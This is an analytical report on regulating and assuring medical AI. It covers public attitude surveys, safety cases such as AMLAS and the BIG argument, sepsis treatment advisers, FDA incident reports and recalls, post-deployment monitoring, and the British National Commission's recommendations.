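The Health Foundation commissioned workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in March and April 2026 to find out what people want from regulation. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* lists 78 participants, but the Commission's report lists 75. Participants put accuracy first. They generally expected a tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time, and they wanted evidence from real-world use. They also wanted human oversight, particularly for diagnosis, and lighter rules for administrative tools. They valued speed as a way to cut waiting times, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured. Once a tool was in use, they wanted continuous monitoring, clear accountability and a regulator able to step in.

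The Commission held focus groups with 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability, all groups that consultations often miss. Participants asked for plain information about when a service uses AI, the option to speak to a person or opt out, and a way to halt a system that causes harm. Carers worried that people with complex needs or little access to digital services would get a worse service. The discussions show what some people need, but 26 participants are too few to establish how common those needs are.

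Much of this concerns the arrangement around the model, which gives some support to the socio-technical approach. But most of the 32 British studies of public attitudes in the Commission's evidence review used hypothetical scenarios, so most people were judging a service they had not experienced.

Question wording also has a large effect on survey results. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 8,000 people in the UK, in which 54% supported using AI for patient care and 33% did not. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,093 adults, in which only 37% supported using AI to help with clinical decisions and 38% opposed it. The King's survey offered a neutral answer, which 23% chose, so the gap may not mean that support fell between the two surveys. The results were more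 similar on safeguards. When asked to choose, 70% in the Health Foundation's survey put a human check ahead of getting test results as quickly as possible. In the King's survey, 76% wanted official approval of AI tools used in patient care even if it delayed them.

In a 2023 survey of about 2,000 American adults, 65.8% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them, according to the University of Michigan's *Adults don't trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm*. These questions were about the health system's conduct rather than the software's accuracy, so a more accurate model might not change the answers much.

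### Does one failure spread distrust?

People often warn that a single scandal could turn the public against all medical AI, or against doctors and the health service. Six participants with a learning disability in the Commission's focus groups predicted that serious mistakes would easily undermine trust. They may be right, but six people are a small sample, and the experiments and surveys test their prediction only indirectly.

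Choi and colleagues show that participants blamed the hospital when an AI tool was involved. This doesn't show that distrust spreads, because participants may have held the hospital responsible for choosing the tool. To show a spread, the researchers would have had to ask whether participants also thought less of the hospital's other services.

OPEN MINDS's *Public Has Negative Perceptions Of AI Use In Health Care Settings* reports a January 2025 experiment in which 1,276 American adults saw invented advertisements for doctors. They rated doctors who advertised their use of AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than doctors whose advertisements didn't mention it, even if the AI did only administrative work. No tool had failed in these advertisements, so AI can harm a doctor's reputation without any error. The experiment doesn't show how much more harm an error would do.

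The evidence linking trust in AI to trust in the health service as a whole is correlational. Scimex's *Most patients don't trust that AI will be used safely* reports that Americans with more trust in their health system were also more likely to trust its use of AI. In Britain, among people who had not knowingly had a clinician use an AI chatbot in a consultation, 62% of those dissatisfied with how the NHS is run would be uncomfortable with it, compared with 48% of those who were satisfied. Distrust could have spread from AI to the health service, but the reverse seems more likely, since most people have known their health service for much longer than its AI.

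The Health Foundation's results give some reason to doubt that distrust spreads easily from one technology to another. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of NHS staff who said that technology makes care worse rose from 6% to 19%, while the share who expected AI to improve care rose from 49% to 57%. If bad experiences with one technology generally damaged confidence in others, we would expect confidence in AI to have fallen. The comparison is loose because one question was about technology now and the other was about AI in the future, and no particular failure occurred between the two surveys.

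The claim that one failure spreads distrust to other AI tools remains mostly an assumption until someone tests it directly with realistic cases. The test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show one group a failure by an AI tool, another the same failure by a doctor, and a third no failure. They could then ask everyone how much they trust an unrelated AI tool, their own doctor and the health service, and ask again some weeks later.

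### Why more trust is not a safety goal

Suppose a doctor working alone would be right in 70 of 100 cases. The doctor then gets advice from a tool that is right in either 80 or 50 of them, and the doctor's own success rate is the same whether the advice is right or wrong. The number of correct decisions depends on how the doctor uses the advice:

| How the doctor uses the advice | Tool right in 80 cases | Tool right in 50 cases |
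|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70 | 70 |
| Follows half of the advice that would change the result | 75 | 60 |
| Always follows it | 80 | 50 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 94 | 85 |

Greater trust improves the doctor's decisions with the stronger tool but worsens them with the weaker one. With either tool, the doctor gains far more from being able to tell good advice from bad. Doing this perfectly is unrealistic, but a doctor who could would make more correct decisions with the weaker tool than one who trusted the stronger tool completely.

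Staff may already have more confidence in AI than the public assumes. In the Health Foundation's survey, 50% of NHS staff agreed that AI systems are more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness, compared with 24% of the public. Some tools may justify that belief. But the public wants staff to check AI outputs, and staff who think AI is usually better than a doctor have less reason to check carefully.

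Attempts to raise trust can also weaken safeguards. Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative clinical process. This description is useful to patients if doctors really do make their own assessment. But a hospital that changes only the description may injure just as many people while receiving fewer of the complaints that help it learn about faults. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues argue in *Before and beyond trust* that building the public's relationship with medical AI on trust is at best ineffective, and that enforceable rules should come first.

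Distrust can also harm patients. Hatherley cites work suggesting that patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, disclose sensitive information and keep to their treatment. A hospital that uses a good tool therefore has reason to want patients' trust. It could publish how often the tool is wrong, how many of those errors staff catch and what happens when they miss one. Some patients would trust the hospital less after reading the figures, which would be reasonable if the figures were bad.

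## Building a safety case for the whole clinical system

A safety case explains why the remaining risk of using a tool on a particular ward is acceptable, in a form that others can check and dispute. Hospitals need this explanation because they may know how often a tool is wrong and how many of its errors staff catch, but not whether those figures are good enough. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after disasters of their own.

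### The parts of a safety case

One line of argument about a sepsis alert is enough to show the parts:

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that could turn out to be false | A nurse learns of every alert in time to act |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim should hold | One ward, its usual staffing, one software version, one threshold |
| Argument | The reasoning that links the evidence to the claim | Alerts go to a phone that the nurse in charge always carries |
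| Evidence | Test results, records or observations | Delivery logs for the past three months |
| Assumption | Something the authors accept without proof | The phone has a signal everywhere on the ward |
| Rebuttal | A reason the claim might be false, with the authors' answer | A nurse in an isolation room can't use the phone, so unopened alerts go to a colleague after five minutes |

Large claims rest on smaller ones, so a full safety case branches like a tree, and engineers often draw it as a diagram. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case as a document that lasts from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

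*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts this approach with compliance, in which people presume a technology is safe because it meets specified technical standards. The Health Foundation, quoted in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, argues that writing a safety case helps expose unstated assumptions. For example, a reader who knows the ward can immediately dispute the assumption about phone signal in the table.

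### AMLAS, stage by stage

The best-known method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if the result is poor.

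1. **Scoping.** The team starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and decides which of them the model has to meet. It should take account of people who check the output, and of automation bias.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these into things it can measure. A sepsis model might have to flag a set share of cases an hour before blood pressure falls (performance), and keep doing so when a blood count is missing (robustness).
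3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a kidney-failure model whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from men.
4. **Learning.** Developers build several candidate models, record why they made each important choice, and test the candidates on data they kept aside.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen. They look for realistic cases that will make it fail.
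6. **Deployment.** The team connects the model to the real system and tests it in realistic situations, perhaps running it silently beside existing practice. It also plans for wrong outputs and checks that its earlier assumptions still hold.

The main benefit is traceability. If someone asks why the model must give an hour's warning, the team can point to the danger to patients that led to that requirement.

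### Two advisers on sepsis treatment

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and Burden, 2021) examines software that learns from old records how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. A sudden change in the vasopressor dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. Habli and colleagues report that the original model recommended such a change in 35% of 2,160 recorded cases, whereas doctors had made such a change in 3% of them.

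The researchers then changed the model's training by adding a penalty proportional to max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0), with doses in micrograms per kilogram per minute. A change of 0.5 therefore incurred no penalty, and a change of 1.25 incurred twice the penalty of a change of 1.0. They also gave the model information about the relative change in dose. After retraining, it recommended sudden changes in 8% of the cases, which was a large improvement but still almost three times the doctors' rate. The penalty could also have a drawback, because a patient whose blood pressure collapses may need a large change.

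In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues applied AMLAS to another adviser, the AI Clinician. From expert opinion and the literature, they defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Doctors had made one of these decisions at 2.2% of 984,269 points in the records. After it was retrained with penalties for these decisions, the model recommended one at 1.9%.

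That comparison depends heavily on the definition of "dangerous". Untreated low blood pressure accounts for 73% of the doctors' decisions classed as dangerous, and doctors left it untreated more than half the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, some of those decisions were sound, and part of the model's advantage may come from treating people who didn't need it. The four dangerous decisions also leave out sudden changes in dose, so a model could beat doctors on all four and still recommend such changes. A safety argument based on hazards covers only the hazards on its list, so it is important to identify them with methods such as STPA before writing the argument.

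Both studies used stored records, so they can't show what doctors would do with the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 228 critical care physicians managed six difficult written cases. The researchers randomly presented the AI's advice as a recommended treatment, as options to consider or as options to avoid, and experts judged the physicians' decisions. The results suggest that testing the advice alone may miss some of its effect on doctors, so a safety case for this kind of AI also needs evidence about the people using it.

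### Where an argument about the model stops

The top claim in AMLAS is that the model meets the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. An explicit assumption of the argument is that those requirements are correct, which has to be shown in a safety case for the overall system. Suppose the requirement is to flag 80% of sepsis cases an hour before blood pressure falls, but the ward needs two hours to respond. Most patients could then get antibiotics too late even if the AMLAS argument is faultless.

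Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, examined how well the method suits health care. They held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers, one whose software reads mammograms and one whose software predicts which patients will need unplanned care. Both accepted the idea of starting from the whole system, but in practice they inferred safety mostly from performance figures. The mammogram company said it was hard to separate better performance from better safety. The other company's targets included an AUC above 0.80.

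The reviewers concluded that AMLAS suits health care if supplemented with guidance specific to the field. They found that it doesn't specify where clinicians should take part or what the hospital should do during deployment, and that it has no stages for later use. The sample of two companies was small, and the review was not independent, because the York programme that developed AMLAS funded it and Ibrahim Habli helped write both the method and the review.

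In theory, a system-level case fills these gaps, but teams often don't do the groundwork for one. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) looked back at 22 projects that the same York programme had supported, seven of them in health and social care. They found that only one, on ambulance calls, had used a method for understanding the wider work system. That count seems slightly strict, because the infusion-pump project had mapped nurses' work with FRAM, but two out of 22 would still be few.

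### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues' BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) is a template for the missing levels. It links four kinds of argument:

- The **ethical argument** is at the top. Its main claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected.
- The **system argument** covers the setting, the people and the safeguards, both in the conditions the designers planned for and outside them.
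- The **model argument** uses AMLAS for a model built for one purpose.
- The **general-purpose model argument** covers systems such as large language models, with evidence from evaluations, audits and deliberate attempts to make them misbehave.

The ethical level can change a decision that the lower levels would support. Suppose a sepsis tool works poorly for pregnant women, and the hospital moves nurses from the maternity ward to answer its alerts elsewhere. The tool might reduce deaths across the hospital, but pregnant women would bear extra risk and gain almost nothing. The template requires the hospital to rule out arrangements in which one group bears risk without benefit.

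The BIG argument has not yet been fully tested in a hospital. Habli and colleagues illustrate different parts of it with a dressing robot, infusion pumps, a satellite that detects wildfires and the sepsis adviser, and they say case studies are urgently needed. The template helps a team identify which arguments it needs to make, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

### A sepsis alert on one ward

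Suppose a hospital wants to use a sepsis alert on a 30-bed ward. Its top claim is that, with the ward's normal staffing, the alert helps patients with sepsis get treatment in time without causing unacceptable harm to anyone else. The case has to say what "in time" means, so the hospital chooses one hour from the alert to the first dose of antibiotics. It then divides the top claim into six smaller ones:

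| Layer or task | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Current readings reach the tool with the right patient, time and units | Tests of the data feed; counts of late and missing values |
| Model | The tool flags at least 80% of cases an hour or more before blood pressure falls, without too many false alarms | A silent trial on this ward, with results for each patient group |
| Interface | The alert reaches the nurse responsible, who can see how old the readings are | Delivery logs; trials with nurses during ordinary work |
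| Staff response | Nurses act on alerts and still notice ill patients whom the tool misses | Simulations with right and wrong alerts; reviews of missed cases |
| Capacity | Nurses and doctors can respond on the busiest shift without neglecting others | Response times by shift; time spent on each alert; delays to other care |
| Monitoring | Someone notices when any of this stops being true, and can change or stop the tool | Practice failures; a named person with that authority |

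A supplier can provide some of the evidence for the first three rows. The hospital has to collect nearly all the evidence for the last three, where a better model helps least. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, point out that warning systems without AI already identify many deteriorating patients, but this doesn't always lead to more treatment.

### One false assumption

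The hospital divided its hour into ten minutes for a nurse to see the alert, 15 to assess the patient, 20 for a doctor to come and 15 to give the antibiotics. The ten-minute figure was an assumption. At night, one nurse covers two bays and often takes 40 minutes to see an alert, so treatment then takes 90 minutes.

The claim about staff response is now false at night, but the damage spreads further:

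- **Model.** In the silent trial, the tool gave at least an hour's warning for 80 of 100 patients with sepsis. For 25 of those 80, the warning was shorter than 90 minutes. If night-time cases are similar, the share flagged early enough falls from 80% to 55%, although the model hasn't changed.
- **Data.** Nurses repeat a patient's measurements after an alert. When they see the alert late, the tool keeps calculating from old readings.
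- **Interface.** Nurses tested the alert with the phone in their hands, so the test said little about a phone in a pocket during a drug round.
- **Capacity.** Patients whom staff reach later are sicker and take longer to treat, which delays the response to the next alert.
- **Monitoring.** Warnings about a broken data feed go to the same phone.

This is a common-cause failure in the argument. The case's six supports seemed independent, but they all depended partly on the same untested claim.

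An average response time can hide long delays at night. If staff open 180 daytime alerts after four minutes each and 20 night-time alerts after 40, the average is under eight minutes. The hospital should therefore replace its assumption about response times with a claim it can check, such as that staff open 95% of alerts within ten minutes on every shift. If the night shift doesn't meet that standard, the hospital could send unopened alerts to a second person by another route, add staff, or use the tool only by day.

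A hospital can't get the local figure from published research. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a study by Adams and colleagues of a different sepsis alert, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. This is a reason for a hospital to care about response times, but the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, and the study's three-hour window is much longer than ten minutes.

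### What patients, staff and developers want assured

The choice of claims also depends on whom the hospital asks. For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), Sujan, White and colleagues interviewed four intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators in 2019 about a pump that would adjust a patient's insulin by itself.

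The patients were broadly positive about the technology, but all four valued the company of nurses. One nurse's comments suggest that this contact also matters for safety. The nurse explained that nurses adjust pumps while they assess the patient, so automation would save only seconds and would remove one occasion for looking at the patient. The hospital would then need evidence that nurses still noticed when a patient was getting worse.

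Staff wanted to keep the skills to take over if the pump failed, and they wanted a manual override and continuous information about what the pump was doing. One asked how the pump would detect a problem if a patient's blood sugar stayed high despite rising doses. Another asked who would be held responsible if a patient died and the pump had given no warning.

Developers mostly discussed the design process. One developer thought AI needed the same evidence and independent oversight as any other medical device. Another wanted data from hospitals after the sale, but asked who would pay for it. Regulators asked about bias in the training data, the rates and consequences of errors, and whether the developer was competent.

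The 26 participants were all in Britain and were discussing a hypothetical pump before the COVID-19 pandemic, so their answers can't show how common each concern is. But a safety case written only by developers could easily have left out the nurse's bedside assessment, which no test of the pump would have revealed.

### Criticisms and replies

A team that sets out to show that a tool is safe may fall into confirmation bias, looking harder for evidence in favour than against. The sepsis team might test response times on a quiet weekday, get a good result and stop. AMLAS partly addresses this by keeping verification separate from development, but that protects only the argument about the model. A hospital could ask someone from another hospital to write the rebuttals, and give that person the authority to delay the launch. The reviewer would need to visit at night, because a document gives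 few clues to what the team never considered.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork, a danger highlighted by a review after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this danger but reply that safety cases work when people approach them with the right mindset. That is probably true, but it makes the method hard to criticise, because its supporters can blame any failure on the wrong mindset. It is more useful to check whether writing the case changed anything, as it did when Jia and colleagues changed how their model learned. If a hospital's case never led to a new threshold, staffing plan or alert route, the hospital has reason to doubt that the case was useful.

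Producing a safety case is a serious burden for small hospitals. AMLAS alone produces 34 items of safety evidence for one component, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's emergency braking. In England, suppliers and NHS organisations are each legally required to write a safety case for digital tools. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 239 organisations about their compliance. Where data were available, 17.3% of the tools in use had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. The survey covered all digital tools, not only AI, and a missing document doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous. But the results show that many safety cases go unwritten even when the law requires them.

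The typical NHS trust in that survey used 49 tools. If each local safety case took one person a week, that person would need about a year to finish the first round, not counting updates. Hospitals can reduce this work by matching the detail of each case to the tool's risk, since an insulin pump needs a much more detailed case than an appointment reminder. They can also share the structure of an argument and reuse the supplier's case, which leaves more time to collect evidence that has to be local, such as how quickly the night nurse responds.

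A safety case can also go out of date, describing last year's software, patients and staffing. Habli and colleagues reply that it should be a living argument, updated as evidence arrives. On the ward, the hospital could link the ten-minute claim to the alert log. After a bad month, the claim would be marked as unsupported and someone would have to decide what to do. This works for assumptions that someone has written down and can measure. It wouldn't detect that nurses had stopped looking closely at patients without alerts, unless someone also reviewed those patients.

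### Do safety cases reduce harm?

No direct evidence shows that safety cases reduce harm to patients. Habli and colleagues advocate safety cases but concede that organisations adopt them because the idea seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it is useful. They also report that critics, including Leveson, have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

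The history of other industries doesn't show whether safety cases improve safety. Several industries adopted them after a disaster, when another disaster soon afterwards was unlikely anyway and other rules were changing too. The safety case work on the two sepsis advisers provides indirect evidence, because it led to models that recommended fewer decisions defined as dangerous. But developers could have added the same penalties for those decisions without writing a safety case, and neither study measured any effect on patients.

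To test whether full system safety cases make care safer, researchers could introduce the same tool at many hospitals and randomly choose half of them to build a full system case with an outside challenger. The others would do only what the law requires. Researchers would then compare treatment delays and injuries, using the same review of patient records at every hospital. Simply comparing English hospitals that write many safety cases with those that write few would be misleading, because hospitals that take the cases seriously probably also report more incidents and so could look more dangerous.

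## Monitoring, incident reports and the duties of each body

A careful manufacturer can look bad in national records of device failures because, like a careful hospital, it reports more incidents. Much of the published evidence on AI devices comes from one such record, MAUDE, a public database in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices.

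### What the American reports describe

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 MAUDE reports on machine-learning devices, filed between 2015 and October 2021. Of these reports, 16% described harm to a patient, 4% described a problem caught just in time, and two-thirds described a hazard that had not yet hurt anyone. The FDA did not record which devices used machine learning, so the researchers took a list of 508 candidates from earlier studies and checked the documents of every device that appeared in a report. This left 25 devices, and one mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

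Most of the 43 harmful events had little to do with a wrong prediction. In 23 of them, a patient received extra X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a failed scan. In three others, moving machinery struck the patient. The researchers attributed 218 of all the reports (82%) to problems with data going into the device. In 203 of those, the device captured no data at all, often because of a mechanical fault, so the 82% mostly doesn't reflect biased or inaccurate data. Only 25 reports mainly concerned errors in the algorithm.

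Only 18 of the 266 reports described problems with how people used a device, but 10 of those 18 involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about the device itself. Reports about use were therefore about four times as likely to involve harm. The true difference may be smaller, because manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports. A manufacturer will probably hear about a broken machine whether or not it hurt anyone, but may hear about a mistake in using a machine only when someone was injured.

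Five reports describe people who had a heart attack while a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor detects some irregular rhythms but can't detect heart attacks, so its output may have been correct. One user took the result to mean nothing was wrong and delayed seeking help. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error. It would be more useful to ask why several users misunderstood the device in the same way, and whether the result screen could prevent that misunderstanding.

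### Recalls and software updates

A recall can mean withdrawing a device or correcting it, for instance with new software. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 43 (4.8%) were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Devices that combined software with hardware were recalled more often than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%), so some of the recalls may have had nothing to do with AI.

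MedTech Dive describes a 2025 study of 950 devices, 60 of which had 182 recall events between them. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

Both studies link recalls to a lack of clinical testing. In Ren and colleagues' data, the recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one. The gap is much smaller once the model accounts for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no safety reports, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. The gap is smaller partly because the statistical method is designed to pull uncertain effects towards zero. These figures don't establish that testing prevents recalls, though it plausibly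 does.

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no report in MAUDE or in the safety notices collected from regulators in 18 European countries. The search relied on product and company names, so it may have missed some reports. If it missed none, a regulator relying on these two sources would have had no warning for half of the recalled devices.

Software also changes after authorisation. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received version updates. An update may fix a fault or introduce one, so this figure doesn't measure failures. But the evidence behind an authorisation may describe a version that hospitals no longer use. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also say that update histories and safety reports are not fully linked, so an investigator may struggle to tell which version was running when something went wrong.

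### Why the reports give no rate of harm

The 16% figure is the share of reports that describe harm, not a patient's risk of harm. If a manufacturer started reporting every harmless malfunction, the percentage would fall even though patients were no safer.

Researchers can't calculate a device's risk from MAUDE reports alone, because MAUDE doesn't record how often people used each device. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, more than 98% of which concerned fewer than five devices. A home glucose monitor had 275 reports. A hospital platform for monitoring patients' vital signs remotely had two, both about emergency alerts that did not reach the right people. If, for example, people had used the glucose monitor 10 million times and the platform 2,000 times, the monitor would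 have 27.5 reports per million uses and the platform 1,000.

The number of reports also depends on whether people notice a problem and report it:

expected reports = uses × incident rate × share of incidents recognised × share of recognised incidents reported

Ten reports from a million uses might mean that there were ten incidents and staff reported them all, or that there were 1,000, of which staff recognised a tenth and reported a tenth of those. Babic and colleagues point out that the companies with the most reports may be the most diligent about reporting.

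Even someone reading an incident report afterwards will find it difficult to tell whether the AI contributed. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. About 25% were potentially related to the AI, and another 35% contained too little information to tell. In Babic and colleagues' sample, every report lacked the location of the event and nearly a third lacked the date. Two reports were filed as deaths, but in one the family said the device was not involved, and in the other nothing indicated that it was.

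### How a cascade disappears from the record

One of the 266 reports does describe a cascade. During the COVID-19 pandemic, someone working at home on a small laptop screen was planning a patient's radiotherapy and accidentally clicked on a function that moved the target area. The colleagues who reviewed and approved the plan did not notice, and the patient's first treatment went to the wrong place. The software's design, the working conditions and a failed check were all involved. But the researchers gave each event a single category, based on its main cause or trigger, so this one counts as a user error and the totals don't show that a review failed.

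Single categories also encourage arguments about whether to blame the person or the product. Babic and colleagues discuss a patient who received a falsely reassuring result from a heart-scan analysis and later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to an analyst rather than its software, so Babic and colleagues consider "injury" an inaccurate label. I disagree, because the analyst and the software together produced the one result the patient received. American rules also list user error among the factors that can make an event reportable. But Babic and colleagues are right that the label gives very little information about what happened.

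Some failures involve no event that anyone could report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, although only 30 have it. The device is badly calibrated, but no single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease still has a 20% chance of not having it. Finding the fault would require comparing many predictions with the patients' actual outcomes. Babic and colleagues also describe doctors who ignore a tool because they find it useless, so nobody has a reason to file a report.

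Jabin (2026), in *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible*, attributes this kind of silence to five causes:

- Automation hides how a system produces its output.
- Each user sees only part of the information, because it is spread across several systems.
- Staff find workarounds, so a badly designed system appears to work.
- Reporting forms expect a single event with a clear cause.
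- Managers treat uptime and a lack of incidents as signs of safety.

In one of Jabin's examples, a laboratory result arrives correctly but appears on a separate screen where the clinician doesn't expect it. Because the system hasn't broken, there is no obvious fault to report.

Jabin's paper offers an argument but no measurements. A careless reader could use it to dismiss any good safety record, because few reported incidents might mean either that a system is safe or that its faults are hidden. A hospital can find out which by having reviewers look for errors in a random sample of patient records and checking how many of those errors staff had reported. If the reviewers find 40 errors and staff had reported two of them, the incident system is catching about 5%.

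New reporting channels may help a little. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, now accepts reports of AI errors through its reporting network (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026). Such a network can collect problems outside the FDA's definitions, but staff still have to suspect the AI before they report it.

Suppose an update changes the scale of a sepsis score, but a hospital keeps its old threshold. Alarms triple, nurses stop opening most of them, and a patient gets antibiotics five hours late. The ward records a delay in treatment. The nurses don't know about the update, and the supplier would find that its software worked as specified. American law may well require a report because the device may have contributed to a serious injury, but nobody involved has a reason to suspect the device. An investigation that starts with the patient and works backwards,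 as England's inquiry into AI scribes can, is more likely to find the cause.

### What monitoring could find

Monitoring can reveal problems with a tool before anyone reports an injury. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) advises British imaging and cancer departments to put a named person in charge and to monitor people, process and product. Monitoring people means checking whether staff use the tool as intended. Monitoring process means checking whether the tool receives every relevant image and returns results promptly. Monitoring product means checking the algorithm's accuracy, ideally against laboratory findings or what later happened to the patient. The college also recommends tracking how often staff and the AI disagree, and whether the tool changes the number of follow-up scans and referrals.

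This guidance covers interactions between layers better than most of the legal rules do, but it is professional guidance, not law, and it leaves out tools based on large language models. The law requires less. Since October 2024, providers have had to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays. The inventory must include the current version and the year the department installed it. If a run of missed fractures began in May, the year alone would not show whether the update came before or after, so departments should record the exact date.

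A single hospital may also take a long time to notice a decline. Suppose a tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% at 20 hospitals, each of which sees five patients a week with the condition. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the fall requires about 140 patients with the condition. One hospital would need 28 weeks, but the 20 hospitals together would need less than two. Pooling can, however, hide a problem at one hospital, perhaps caused by a new scanner. If sensitivity fell to 70% at only one of the 20, the combined figure would slip from 80% to 79.5%, which nobody would notice. The college runs a registry that helps hospitals find others with the same tool, so they could compare results site by site as well as pooling them.

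There is little evidence on how well such monitoring works in practice, although all 25 reviews that El Arab and colleagues examined favour it. El Arab and colleagues caution that these reviews may draw on the same influential papers, so their recommendations should not be counted as independent findings. For language models, evidence is also lacking at an earlier stage, because few studies are prospective randomised trials. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 4,609 clinical studies of these models. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of those 1,048 were prospective randomised trials.

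### Who is responsible for what

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a division of responsibility between makers, hospitals and clinicians. The table combines it with the usual role of a regulator:

| Body | What it should do | What it may be unable to see or do |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Choose a valid target, document limitations, control versions, report and correct faults | See local staffing, thresholds and other suppliers' tools |
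| Hospital | Test the tool locally, design the workflow, check capacity, monitor, respond to incidents | Find out exactly what an update changed |
| Clinician | Question doubtful outputs, override them, report problems | See patterns across patients, or find time to check |
| Regulator | Authorise devices, collect reports, force makers to act | See how busy a ward is, or regulate software that isn't a medical device |

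In the example of the changed sepsis score, the supplier knows about the new scale, the hospital controls the threshold, and the nurses know they have stopped opening alarms. Each could do their own job reasonably well without anyone putting these facts together. The hospital is best placed to connect them, but only if the supplier is required to announce changes in terms a ward can use, such as "at your present threshold, expect three times as many alarms".

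England has two clinical safety standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to organisations that make the systems, and DCB0160 applies to those that deploy and use them. Both require the organisation to manage clinical risks and set out its reasoning in a safety case. Because DCB0160 covers the local setting, a hospital that followed it thoroughly would have to consider staffing and workflow as well as the product. However, compliance is weak, and most of the digital tools in Oskrochi and colleagues' survey had no safety case under either standard.

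Liability doesn't fill these gaps reliably, because a court gets involved only after someone has been hurt and has connected the injury with the tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review of clinical evidence and implementation, lists failure to act, automation bias, poor integration and unmonitored drift among the sources of legal risk. It warns that authorisation doesn't settle questions of negligence or product liability, and that retraining a model locally or using it outside its approved purpose may change who is liable. The review advises hospitals to decide in advance who reads alerts, how quickly they must respond and what happens when the system is down, which is sensible for safety too.

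### The British recommendations

The National Commission asked for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026 and received 761 responses. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing framework was sufficient. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't measure general opinion. *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, interprets the responses as a call for significant reform but not a complete overhaul.

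In September 2026 the Commission published its recommendations, including four that the MHRA highlights:

- **Staged authorisation.** A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, like a learner driver with L-plates, and gain fuller authorisation after it had shown that it was safe in real use.
- **Continuous monitoring.** Makers and regulators would follow AI devices throughout their working life instead of relying on a single approval.
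- **Public safety information.** Anyone could look up a particular AI device and see its safety record, including adverse incidents.
- **Stronger powers.** The MHRA could act more decisively against systems that fall short.

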